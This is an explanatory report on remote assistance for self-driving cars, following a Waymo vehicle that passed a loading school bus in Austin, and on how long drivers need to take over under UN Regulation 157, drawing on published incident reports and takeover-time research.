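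The possible explanations for the error are guesses. The three cars that overtook the bus drove between it and the Waymo, and any of them could have briefly hidden the stop arms. A strobing lamp is dark for part of each cycle, so the bus's lights could look off in a still image. The agent may also have seen one car after another drive past and taken this as a sign that the bus was not loading.

The prompt's wording may also have contributed, because it contains two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was one with its signals off. The car's software had no way to tell which the agent meant, and the agent may not have distinguished the two either. It is not public whether the agent could have answered "I can't tell".

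The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey suggested that the agent might instead have lacked a US driving licence or received outdated information over a slow connection. The agent's location makes both unlikely, because Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines and the median delay to its American centres is 150 milliseconds. This connection could have been slower than the median, but a 150-millisecond delay would barely change the view of a bus with its stop arms out.

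### The earlier defect and the later inquiries

Waymo cars had been passing school buses since the autumn, for a different reason. In its defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to an August 2025 software release. A car would stop for a school bus, then wrongly predict that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations from this cause between 25 September and 14 November. It updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, and in December it issued a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

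The January event came almost two months after that fix. The NTSB has not reported whether any of the old behaviour remained, but this time the car moved off after a person had answered. So even after a company corrects how its cars treat school buses, a car can still pass one if a person's answer can release it from its stop.

CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more violations after the November update. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS he was confident that the cars did better around school buses than human drivers. Philip Koopman disagreed in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimating in what he called a back-of-the-envelope calculation that Waymo's record on these violations was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Neither man published enough to settle the question.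 Koopman also pointed out that most of the reports come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, so other cities may have had similar events that nobody recorded.

The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months and had not published a probable cause by the autumn of 2026. Its recommendations will not bind Waymo, but NHTSA can order a recall. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the violations had happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA wants to know what caused the later violations, and the causes could include answers from agents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

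### The promise that cars reject bad advice

All seven companies that Markey questioned assured him that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. Aurora wrote that its trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so, and Motional wrote that its cars will not move if they detect an object in the planned path. Zoox wrote that its robotaxis would ignore guidance based on an outdated picture of the scene if it conflicted with actual conditions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes what agents provide as advice that the car's system "can decide to use or reject". Markey's office concluded that the Austin event casts doubt on these assurances.

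The companies probably have such a check, and it probably works for the cases they describe. Waymo has published a video in which an agent proposes a path around an obstacle, and the car holds back because a cyclist is about to enter that path. The car can do this because it compares the proposed path with measurements from its own sensors, which detect the cyclist whatever the agent suggests.

The software has much less to check an operator's answer against when the question is about what a scene means. The car sent the prompt because a person might know better than its software whether the signals were active, so asking would be pointless if the software rejected every answer that differed from its own estimate. The collision check may well have been working in Austin, because the lane was clear and the car hit nothing. But the law makes drivers wait because a child can step out from in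 front of a bus, where no sensor can detect them in time.

The car's software therefore needs a rule for how much weight to give an agent's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 cars stop for what may be a loading school bus, and the software puts the chance of active signals at 90% each time. If that estimate is well calibrated, 900 of the buses are loading and 100 are not. If agents answer correctly 98% of the time, they will wrongly answer "No" for 18 of the 900 loading buses and rightly answer "No" for 98 of the other 100. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers, nearly one in six, will be wrong.

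| Rule for the car | Cars that pass a loading bus | Cars that wait without need |
|---|---|---|
| Obey every "No" | 18 | 2 |
| Ask a second agent after a "No", and go only if both agree | 0.4 | 4 |
| Never go while the estimate is 90% | 0 | 100 |

The software's estimate was already strong evidence against the agent's answer, even though the agent is right 98% of the time. The second rule requires 116 extra answers and removes almost all the dangerous errors if the two agents make mistakes independently. Two agents who look at the same frame, with the same car hiding the stop arm, will tend to make the same mistake, so the second agent should get a newer picture.

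The third rule is even better if the wait is short, and a bus usually finishes loading and leaves. It fails when a bus breaks down with its lights off, because the car eventually has to get past. A company could combine the rules by having the car wait a minute or two before contacting the operator.

Koopman argues from the same facts, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, that supplying one additional input is enough to make someone legally a driver, even without a steering wheel or pedals. On his reading, a Waymo may drop to a lower level of automation for some tens of seconds while it waits for help, and then return to driving itself. Waymo rejects this, since its software steers and brakes throughout. For the design of the request, the legal label matters less than the agent's effect on the car. If the car goes when the agent answers "No" and stays when the agent answers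 "Yes", the agent has made the driving decision and needs the information a driver would have.

### How old the picture is

Markey's inquiry collected the one-way delay, or latency, between the vehicles and the people who assist them. These are the figures the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published, in milliseconds:

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
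| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | not published |
| Nuro | 200 | not published |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | not published |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | not published |
| Zoox | not published | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | not given | not given |

Markey's office cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has found the equivalent limit for remote assistance. There may be no single limit. At 35 miles an hour, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street, a car covers nearly four metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters a great deal to someone steering it. A child walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 35 centimetres in that time. When a stationary car sends an operator a query about a bus, the difference in delay between the fastest and slowest networks in the table is negligible.

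Waymo's figures also measure only transmission time. Its letter explains that they exclude the time the system takes to assign a request and an agent takes to review and answer it. These steps take seconds, or minutes during a surge. In six seconds the same child walks more than eight metres, which is over two lanes. A company could therefore halve its latency and hardly change how old the scene is when an agent's answer arrives.

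Suppose an agent looks at a bus whose lights are off, thinks for four seconds and answers "No". If the driver switches on the lights during those four seconds, the answer is wrong by the time the car receives it. A live feed helps only if the agent is still looking at the lights. The car should therefore link each answer to the last moment the agent saw, and discard the answer if the scene has since changed in a way that affects it. In its letter, May Mobility describes similar controls that prevent its vehicles from executing expired commands.

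A late answer does the most damage when the operator's video looks live but is not. When traffic is stationary, for example, a frozen picture looks the same as a live one. The request should show the age of the newest frame in seconds and disable the answer buttons once it passes a limit. Tesla already checks connection quality before its vehicles accept any command.

### Seconds of viewing

An agent who opens a request has to work out what is happening on the street from scratch. Lu, Coster and de Winter measured how long this takes drivers in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 people 24 animated clips each of traffic on a three-lane road, seen from the driver's seat. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the cars they remembered on an overhead view of the road and indicated how fast each was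 going relative to their own.

Participants' reconstructions of how many cars there were and where improved with viewing time up to somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed kept improving up to 20 seconds, the longest clip in the study, so a person needs at least that long to learn how fast the cars are moving.

If Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" per answer means five or six seconds, its agents typically answer before they could have formed a picture of the whole scene. This isn't necessarily a fault, because most questions concern one object, while the people in the laboratory had to remember every car. Agents also have practice, and a drawing of the scene from the car's sensors saves them from working out the layout.

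How much viewing is enough depends on the question:

- To tell whether a dark shape is a shadow, an agent needs one clear picture of it, perhaps from two angles.
- To tell whether a bus's signals are on, the agent needs a clip long enough to include several flashes, with nothing passing in front.
- To choose a path around a blocked lane, the agent needs the layout of the street, so the result of 7 to 12 seconds applies.
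- To judge whether a gap in traffic is large enough, the agent needs speeds, which took 20 seconds or more. By then the gap has gone.

Companies should leave questions of the last kind to the car, and Waymo writes that it does not design its requests to help avoid collisions in real time. An agent cannot answer the school bus question from a single picture, though it looks as easy as the shadow question. An interface that shows a still image and the same two buttons for every request hides this difference from the agent.

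*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in a simulator at Delft, each with seven seconds before a collision. Drivers with higher situation awareness responded sooner. How well they then drove depended more on their spare capacity, the difference between what a person can handle and what the task demands. A remote agent does not drive, but a screen that raises awareness by adding more to read also uses some of that capacity.

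### Replay or a list of changes

A supervisor who keeps the same drones for a whole shift already knows the scene but has to find out what happened while they were attending to something else. Replay is the obvious aid, as it is for a television viewer who has missed a goal.

In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), St. John, Smallman and Manes had people watch a display of moving aircraft for significant changes, then called them away. When they returned, some could replay the period they had missed. Others had a table that logged each change as it happened and was linked to the aircraft on the map. The table helped people recover, but the replay did not. The paper's subtitle, *The Beguiling Utility of Instant Replay*, suggests that replay can seem more useful than it is. Relying on what users ask for can therefore mislead designers.

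Arithmetic explains much of the trouble with replay. While a person watches the past, the present moves on. After an absence of 12 seconds, a replay at twice normal speed takes six seconds, in which six new seconds go by unseen. Replaying those takes three more, and so on. The time to catch up completely is:

**time to catch up = length of absence ÷ (replay speed − 1)**

An operator who replays missed events at normal speed never catches up with live ones. At double speed, catching up after missing 12 seconds takes another 12 seconds. At four times normal speed it takes four, but brief events are easy to miss. A list of changes avoids this problem if few things changed, because it takes about as long to read after a ten-minute absence as after a ten-second one.

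Scott, Cummings and colleagues built recovery aids at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for people who supervise simulated drones. In the later study *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (2014), Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings interrupted people who were acting as the commander of a team of drone operators. A second display beside the main one showed past events on a timeline that the commander could explore. People recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately with the timeline. This fits the earlier result, because a timeline is also a list of events that someone can scan without watching them in order.

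Both studies used simulated missions in which the software had an exact record of what had changed, which a car on a street does not have. If the software in Austin failed to recognise the stop arms, a list of changes would have left them out, and an agent who trusted the list would have been worse off than one who watched the video. The video shows the arms whether or not the software recognised them. For questions about things the software may have misread, a list should include uncertain entries, such as "possible red lights", and each entry should open a few seconds of video from that moment, so that the agent can find the right moment and judge it from the footage.

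### The school bus request, redesigned

The street and the prompt in this example are from 12 January, and the rest is hypothetical. The car has stopped and has no passenger, and its software estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active.

| Part of the request | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Question | "Is this a school bus?" and, separately, "Are its red lights flashing or its stop arms out?" Each has the answers yes, no and can't tell. |
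| Picture | A four-second clip of the side and lights of the bus, then the live feed |
| Age | "Newest frame: 0.3 seconds old". The buttons lock if this exceeds two seconds. |
| What changed | "Bus stopped 14 seconds ago. Possible red lights since 12 seconds ago. Three cars have overtaken it." |
| The software's estimate | "Signals active: 90%", which appears only after the agent has answered |
| If yes | The car waits until the lights are off and the arms are in. |
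| If no | The estimate disagrees, so the car stays and a second agent gets a newer clip. |
| If can't tell, or no answer | The car stays where it is and asks again after a minute. |

The agent reads two short questions in about two seconds, watches the clip for four and answers in two, eight seconds in all. A correct answer ends the exchange. If the agent answers "No", the software shows its estimate and the line about possible red lights, and the agent can open the video from 12 seconds ago. If the agent still answers "No", the second agent looks.

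Splitting the question removes the ambiguity of a single "No". If the agent answers that this is a school bus and that its signals are off, the software can check each part separately. Koopman mentions that online tracking software gives the positions of school buses, which could serve as a third source for checking whether the vehicle is one. If the car's software has data showing that a district's bus is due at that corner at 7:55 on a school morning, it hardly needs to query the agent about the type of vehicle.

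The rows on what the car will do matter as much as the picture. On 12 January the agent may not have known that answering "No" would send the car past the bus at once. Agents have less reason to look again if they believe their answer is one opinion among many and that the car will check it against its sensors. The companies' assurance may therefore do harm in the control room if staff rely on it. Waymo's letter also says that cars contact remote assistance as an extra safeguard even when they can confidently proceed, so an agent cannot infer from a request that the software is unsure.

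The request has no countdown because a delay in answering makes nothing worse. Texas law required the car to stay stopped, and the traffic behind it had to stop too. If the car had stopped on a level crossing, the request would need to show the seconds left at the top of the screen, and the car would need to do something different if nobody answered.

### The case for showing less

If the fuller request added five seconds to a 30-second answer, the average number of busy agents in the earlier illustration of an ordinary day would rise from 25 to 29. In the blackout illustration, the wait at each dark junction would rise from 3.9 minutes to 4.9. An operations manager would have a good argument for refusing to add five seconds to every request.

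The form should be longer only where a wrong answer could hurt someone. If one request in 50 concerns a school bus, a level crossing or an emergency scene, spending five more seconds on each of those adds a tenth of a second to the average handling time. Waymo already matches types of request to certified agents, so it could attach a longer form to some types. But it measures its agents by correctness and handling time, and an agent trying to be quick will skip a clip that the form does not require. Handling time should probably not count for the dangerous types.

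A suggested answer can also bias the person who reads it. Suppose the software makes the opposite mistake and, at 1,000 stops, gives a 90% chance that the signals are off. They are on at 100 of these stops. If every agent looks and is right 98% of the time, two cars will pass a loading bus. If half the agents accept the displayed estimate without looking, 51 cars will pass, 50 because nobody looked and one because an agent looked and erred. An agent who copies the estimate adds no information, but the software counts the copy as a second opinion and raises its confidence estimate.

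Motional's method is the most exposed to this, because its cars send the agent a proposed plan that the agent can approve with one action. It is also faster, and may be the better choice for a delivery bay full of parked vans. When the stakes are higher, the four-drone experiment gives a reason for caution, since there were more friendly-fire errors at its superactive level.

Hiding the software's estimate until the agent has answered keeps the two judgements independent and takes extra time only when they differ. With the numbers used above, that would happen at 116 of the first 1,000 stops. Hiding the estimate also removes a useful hint about where to look. The interface could still give that hint by drawing a box around the bus's lights without showing a percentage.

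Waymo could find out how much context is enough without waiting for the NTSB. It already trains agents on recordings of real events, and it could add recordings with known correct answers to the live queue at quiet times. Some agents would see a still image, some a four-second clip and some a clip with a list of changes. If agents gave ten wrong answers on 500 recorded school buses shown in one format, the error rate would be about 2%, as assumed here. If they gave none, the true rate would probably be below 0.6%, and the company would know how much the extra seconds had reduced errors.

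## Automated cars and the seconds a driver gets to take over

The car in Austin could have waited for an answer until the bus drove off. But a self-driving car on a motorway at 130 km/h may have only a few hundred metres left before its software can no longer drive, and the person it alerts may be watching a film in the driver's seat. Researchers have measured this handover more thoroughly than any other. It is also the simplest, with one person, one machine and no queue. The times they found are close to a best case for remote driving, since a distant supervisor can't see the road directly and may be busy with another vehicle.

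### The sequence in Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes within its lane while the driver does something else. The car may do this only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have the two directions of traffic physically separated. The first version took effect in January 2021 and limited the speed to 60 km/h, which in practice confined the system to traffic jams. The current version took effect in January 2023 and allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a place to stop.

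When the software reaches its limits, it makes a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. The table shows the case of a car at 130 km/h whose driver never responds. It assumes that the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the hardest braking that the regulation allows for this stop.

| Time | What the car does | Distance covered |
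|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel, with a sound, a vibration or both. Stops films on its own screens. | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Strengthens the warning, which must now include vibration or another signal the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts its own stopping manoeuvre and turns on the hazard lights. The warning changes again, for example to a flashing red wheel. | 361 m |
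| 19 s | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

Manufacturers must give the driver at least ten seconds to take over, and the driver can still do so while the car is braking. Taking hold of the wheel ends the takeover request only if the car can confirm that the driver is attentive, for instance because their eyes are on the road or the mirrors. If the driver doesn't take over, the car must stop in the least risky place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, or else in its own lane. It stays there until someone drives it away, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the automation again.

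If the car knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, this means at least 19 seconds and 524 metres before the exit. If the car discovers the problem on the way, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must ask at once, and the driver may have less than ten seconds to take over. At 130 km/h, the car's sensors must reach at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in just over four seconds. This is enough only because the car has to avoid an obstacle itself. Braking at 5 metres per second squared from that speed takes about 130 metres, so the car can stop in time even if the driver isn't paying attention.

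In an emergency, the regulation requires the car to act without relying on the driver. If braking at less than 5 metres per second squared would no longer prevent a collision, the car must brake as hard as necessary or swerve. The driver sees a visual signal, and the car may delay handing over control until the danger has passed. It then carries on driving. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or of the brakes, the car may start its stopping manoeuvre immediately, so the driver can get the least warning when the automation is least able to help.

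The regulation also tries to prevent a takeover request from reaching an empty seat or a sleeping driver. The car must ask the driver to take over if they leave the seat for more than a second or unbuckle the belt. It also checks for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and at least two of these must have indicated an available driver within the last 30 seconds. If they have not, the car gives a warning, and if the signs are still missing 15 seconds later, it makes a takeover request. The car could therefore drive on for up to 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds after the driver falls asleep before it begins to stop, even if the manufacturer uses the shortest wait after the request, which is 10 seconds.

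### The rules that may replace the fixed seconds

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022) lists later changes, including four supplements to Regulation 157 on matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference. None of the supplements, as described there, alters the four or the ten seconds. The bigger change is Regulation 185, a separate regulation for automated driving in general. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, together with a parallel technical regulation for countries that certify vehicles differently, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

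The forum has adopted the regulation, but it takes effect only if no more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). The United Nations received the draft on 28 July, so the regulation can take effect about the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Regulation 185 requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The system also has to manage transitions between automated and manual control (Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). The drafts rely more on this case and on monitoring cars in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the forum's minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs'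 *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt a lane-keeping system from Regulation 157 if it already has approval under the new rules.

A manufacturer that takes this route may have to justify its own number of seconds. That could be an improvement, because ten seconds is long for an alert driver but short for one who is reading. It also makes the experiments matter more, along with whether the people assessing a safety case look beyond the average.

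### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies that reported 520 average takeover times. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives the overall average from that work as 2.72 seconds. The individual averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the overall figure is of little use without the circumstances. For example, de Winter and others measured 0.87 seconds when people only had to brake at a bright red stop sign.

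Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of this variation in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, looked for correlations across experiments, and combined both in one statistical model. All three methods gave the same list. Drivers took over sooner in these circumstances:

- The situation was more urgent.
- They were not holding a device or doing another task that needed their eyes.
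- They had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.
- The warning used sound or vibration, compared with a visual warning alone or no warning.

Regulation 157 does not fully address the finding on handheld devices. It makes the car switch off films on its own screens, but not on a phone in the driver's hand. The finding on practice makes simulator results harder to apply to real driving, because participants may get several takeover requests within an hour, while the owner of a reliable car may go months without one. The first takeover in an experiment is therefore probably a better guide than later ones, and pooling them makes drivers look faster than they will be on the road.

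For the type of warning, Yoon and colleagues (2019) compared every combination of three signals. Liang and colleagues reproduce their average takeover times, in seconds:

| Warning | Driver on a phone call | Driver watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Vibration | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Sound | 2.32 | 2.23 |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 | 1.88 |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| Sound and vibration | 2.18 | 2.05 |
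| All three | 2.22 | 1.95 |

Two signals beat one by about 0.3 seconds on average, whatever the driver was doing, and a third signal added nothing. Regulation 157 requires two from the start, which fits. The gain is small beside the differences between people, though, since the standard deviation was around one second in every row. (The standard deviation measures how far individual times typically lie from the average.)

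Road conditions affect takeover time more than the choice of signal does. Körber and colleagues (2016) found that younger drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation never added more than 0.4 seconds. Studies disagree about the effect of age. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between younger and older drivers, while Li and colleagues (2018) found that, after reading, older drivers needed 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age across the studies they pooled.

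Almost all these experiments used driving simulators. Favarò and colleagues (2019) reported 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers, and Liang and colleagues used those data to calculate an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds. People who test prototypes are probably watching the road and expecting trouble, so this figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

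Many simulator studies also test a situation that Regulation 157 requires the car to handle itself. In all six experiments behind a prediction model by Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018), for instance, two crashed vehicles blocked the lane, and a compliant car would have to stop for them. The results of such studies apply more directly when the automation fails or when a remote supervisor's vehicle cannot stop by itself.

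### Slower when there is more time

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reviewed 25 experiments, and the four time budgets that researchers used most often show how the budget and the response go together:

| Time budget | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

Drivers with the longest time budget had four more seconds than those with the shortest, and took almost two seconds longer to take over. These averages come from different experiments, so some of the difference may be due to the driving scenes. But Zhang and colleagues also found the link between urgency and takeover time when they compared conditions within single experiments.

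Part of the explanation is that takeover time measures how soon drivers choose to act as well as how fast they can. A driver who sees a crashed lorry three seconds ahead acts as fast as possible, while one with half a minute can first finish a sentence, put the phone somewhere safe and check the mirrors. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates the two. Until that is done, we can't infer from a long takeover time under a long budget that the driver needed that long, or from a short one under a three-second budget that three seconds was enough.

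A driver can take over quickly but badly. Researchers commonly measure takeover time up to the moment the steering wheel has turned more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel, so a driver who stamps on the brake without looking in the mirror records a very short time. Zeeb and colleagues found that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes between situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. Understanding the scene takes longer. In the viewing experiments with animated traffic clips, people needed at least seven seconds to place the surrounding cars well.

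Two older reviews reached similar numbers based on driving quality. Radlmayr and Bengler (2015) concluded from 11 studies that less than seven seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and Walch and colleagues (2017) concluded from 17 that ten seconds seemed adequate. The minimum in Regulation 157 is also ten seconds. Neither review could establish what share of drivers would still be late, which must be known to judge whether a warning time is safe.

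Liang and colleagues go further and describe the relationship between time budget and takeover performance as an inverted U, in which takeovers improve once the budget exceeds the time a driver needs and get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. The rise is well supported, but the fall is less so, because some of the studies they cite, such as Wan and Wu's, found only that extra time stops making takeovers much safer, which would be a plateau. A decline might come from drivers who lose alertness, or who take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it, as Huang and Pitts (2022) warn. Because the curve is qualitative, designers cannot use it to find the point at which more time begins to do harm.

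### The slowest driver in a hundred

The average takeover time is a bad basis for a time budget because takeover times are skewed, with some drivers taking two or three times as long as the average.

Take the older readers in Li and colleagues' experiment, who took 4.33 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 1.84. Assume that their times follow a lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the times form the usual bell shape. The median and the percentiles then follow from the average and the standard deviation:

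**s = √ln(1 + (standard deviation ÷ average)²)**

**median = average ÷ √(1 + (standard deviation ÷ average)²)**

**percentile = median × e^(z × s)**

Here z is 1.64 for the 95th percentile and 2.33 for the 99th. For these drivers s is 0.41 and the median is 4.0 seconds. The 99th percentile is 4.0 × e^(2.33 × 0.41), or about 10.3 seconds. Doing the same for two other groups gives:

| Drivers | Average | Slowest 1 in 20 takes over | Slowest 1 in 100 takes over | Slowest 1 in 1,000 takes over |
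|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a video, visual and vibration warning | 1.9 s | 3.4 s | 4.5 s | 6.1 s |
| Younger, no other task, dense traffic | 3.5 s | 5.7 s | 7.1 s | 9.1 s |
| Older, reading, light traffic | 4.3 s | 7.8 s | 10.3 s | 14.0 s |

If drivers got only the average takeover time, 42% of the older drivers who were reading would take over too late. With seven seconds, 8% would be late, and with ten seconds, 1.2%. If 100,000 such drivers each got one request a day, about 1,200 of them would still not be ready after ten seconds, when the car was allowed to begin stopping. In most of these cases the car would brake on a motorway with its hazard lights on, which is much better than a crash but not harmless.

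An ordinary bell curve with the same average and spread would put only 0.1% of these drivers beyond ten seconds, less than a tenth as many as the skewed curve. Some evidence supports the skewed curve. Zhang and colleagues found that the average was typically 12% longer than the median in the 14 studies that reported both. On a lognormal curve, that gap implies a standard deviation of about half the average, close to what Li and colleagues measured. But this evidence doesn't establish the shape of the far end, where the choice of curve matters most.

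Most experiments can't establish how long the slowest drivers need to take over. Many of the studies had about 20 participants, and in a group that size there is an 82% chance that nobody is slower than the true 99th percentile. Volunteers in a simulator also know that something will happen, and they are not as tired as someone driving home from a third night shift that week.

Zhang and colleagues found that the average takeover time and its standard deviation rise together, so a designer can estimate from the average how long the slowest drivers will take. In the three groups in the table, the slowest one in 100 took between 2.0 and 2.4 times the average. Anything that shortens the average by 0.3 seconds, as a second warning signal did, should therefore shorten the slowest drivers' times by more than half a second. A distraction that adds a second to the average may add two or more for the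 drivers who were already slowest.

Lengthening the budget helps less than these figures suggest, because drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. The published averages suggest that they use a smaller fraction of a longer budget, 33% of 60 seconds compared with 43% of seven seconds, so more time does help. If the fraction stayed the same, a longer budget would leave just as many drivers late.

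The records required by Regulation 157 could eventually provide better data than the simulators. Every car approved under it must record the date and time, to the second, of each takeover request, driver takeover and stopping manoeuvre, along with the cause of each request. Timing to the second is too coarse to compare responses to a chime and a vibration, but precise enough to count how many drivers took eight, 12 or 20 seconds. Access to the records depends on national law, so regulators would have to ask for them.

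### Budgets that fit the driver

Since no single number suits everyone, Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long this driver will need in this situation and add a buffer:

**time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer**

The car already has much of the information it needs to set the warning time. It monitors the driver's eyes and head to check that the driver is available, and it detects how dense the traffic is. In the example, it could give 4.5 seconds of warning to drivers watching a video and 10.3 seconds to older drivers who are reading, and about 1% of each group would take over late.

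Underestimating the time a driver needs to take over is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the car mistakes an older reader for someone watching a video and gives them 4.5 seconds, the chance that they are late rises from 1% to 38%. The opposite mistake gives a video watcher almost six seconds more than necessary, which will probably cause some impatience at worst. The car should therefore require much stronger evidence to shorten the warning than to lengthen it. Regulation 157 already allows manufacturers to make the car wait longer than ten seconds for the driver, but not less, except in severe failures.

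The buffer also has to cover the time a driver needs to look around after taking the wheel, as well as errors in the prediction. If the car predicts four seconds and adds two, but its usual error is two seconds, that error can leave the driver no time to look around. A car that learns from its driver's previous takeovers may also allow too little time, since a driver who once grabbed the wheel in two seconds would get less time on the next takeover.

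A car can give its driver more time only by detecting the problem sooner or reaching it later. Slowing down delays its arrival, and Regulation 157 allows this during a takeover request. Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a lane closure 500 metres ahead. It arrives in 14 seconds if it keeps its speed, or in 20 if it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, to 80 km/h. Every driver gains six seconds, including those whose slow response no camera would have predicted. However, faster traffic comes up from behind, so the gain shrinks on a busy road.

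Drivers could also set the notice period themselves, for instance by asking for a minute's warning before every exit. This has no downside for events known in advance. Relying on it alone would be risky, because the people who choose the shortest notice may be the ones who overestimate how quickly they can take over.

The review concludes that adaptive budgets are promising and need further investigation. A fair trial would have to compare them with a fixed budget as long as the longest adaptive one, because they could beat a fixed seven seconds just by giving more time to the drivers who needed it.

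### Showing the seconds that remain

Regulation 157 does not require the car to show how much time is left before it starts to stop. The driver gets warnings in stages instead, much as pilots do from some cockpit alerts. The warning gets stronger within four seconds, and the signal changes when the car starts to stop. These stages show that the situation is getting more urgent, but a driver who hears the first chime cannot tell whether the car will start to stop in ten seconds or in 30. Ten seconds is normally the minimum, but after a severe failure the car may start to stop immediately.

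That uncertainty is the best argument for a countdown. Drivers who don't know how long they have should assume they have very little time and grab the wheel immediately, the kind of hurried takeover that proved risky in the experiments with short warning times. If the display shows 25 seconds left, they can look at the road and find the cars around them before taking over. A countdown also lets drivers tell a routine exit from a real problem without learning what different chimes mean.

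There is little experimental evidence on countdowns. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Politis and colleagues (2018) in which the request came with a 60-second countdown. Drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. If the times are lognormally distributed, as assumed before, about one driver in 100 would have used more than 50 seconds, so most neither panicked nor left it to the end. But the average does not separate the effect of the countdown from the effect of having a whole minute. Separating them would require giving two groups the same minute, one with the countdown and one with an ordinary warning, and comparing their mirror checks and first seconds of steering as well as their response times.

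The argument against a countdown is that people wait until the deadline is near before they act. Suppose that the older readers in the example get a minute's warning but keep reading until the display shows five seconds, and then need as long to take over as they did in the experiment. About 29% of them would be late, compared with 1.2% if they responded at once to a ten-second request. A long countdown therefore helps only if people begin early, and it doesn't show them when to begin. A countdown from five seconds could also frighten a driver into the overreaction it was supposed to prevent.

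The car could avoid both problems by counting down to the takeover request instead of to the deadline. Before a planned exit, it could show "Take over in 60 seconds" and demand nothing of the driver until the count reached zero. It would then start the sequence in Regulation 157, with a chime, a stronger warning and at least ten more seconds before the stop. Drivers could finish reading a paragraph during the countdown, and those who waited until the last moment would still have the full time to take over. Some would learn that they had extra time after zero, but the manufacturer would at least have based that reserve on the slowest takeovers.

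A countdown works for exits because the car can calculate when it will arrive. For fog that thickens gradually or a camera that is getting dirty, the car may have only a rough estimate, and drivers learn not to trust a countdown that jumps from 20 seconds to six. Staged warnings suit these cases better, but drivers may come to ignore the first stage because a second always follows. A first stage that usually clears by itself is in effect a false alarm, and false alarms made the student pilots in the drone experiments slow to act.

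Some signals can change gradually, without numbers or stages. In a proposal on guidance for the new UN rules, the European Transport Safety Council, the Netherlands and the UK say that a car should continuously present enough information for the user to take over, for example through ambient lighting, indicator lamps or changes in the dashboard's colour (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The same lights could show time running out, and a driver reading a book would notice the cabin turning slowly from blue to amber without looking up. The driver could not tell from the colour whether 20 or 12 seconds remained, but may not need to know.

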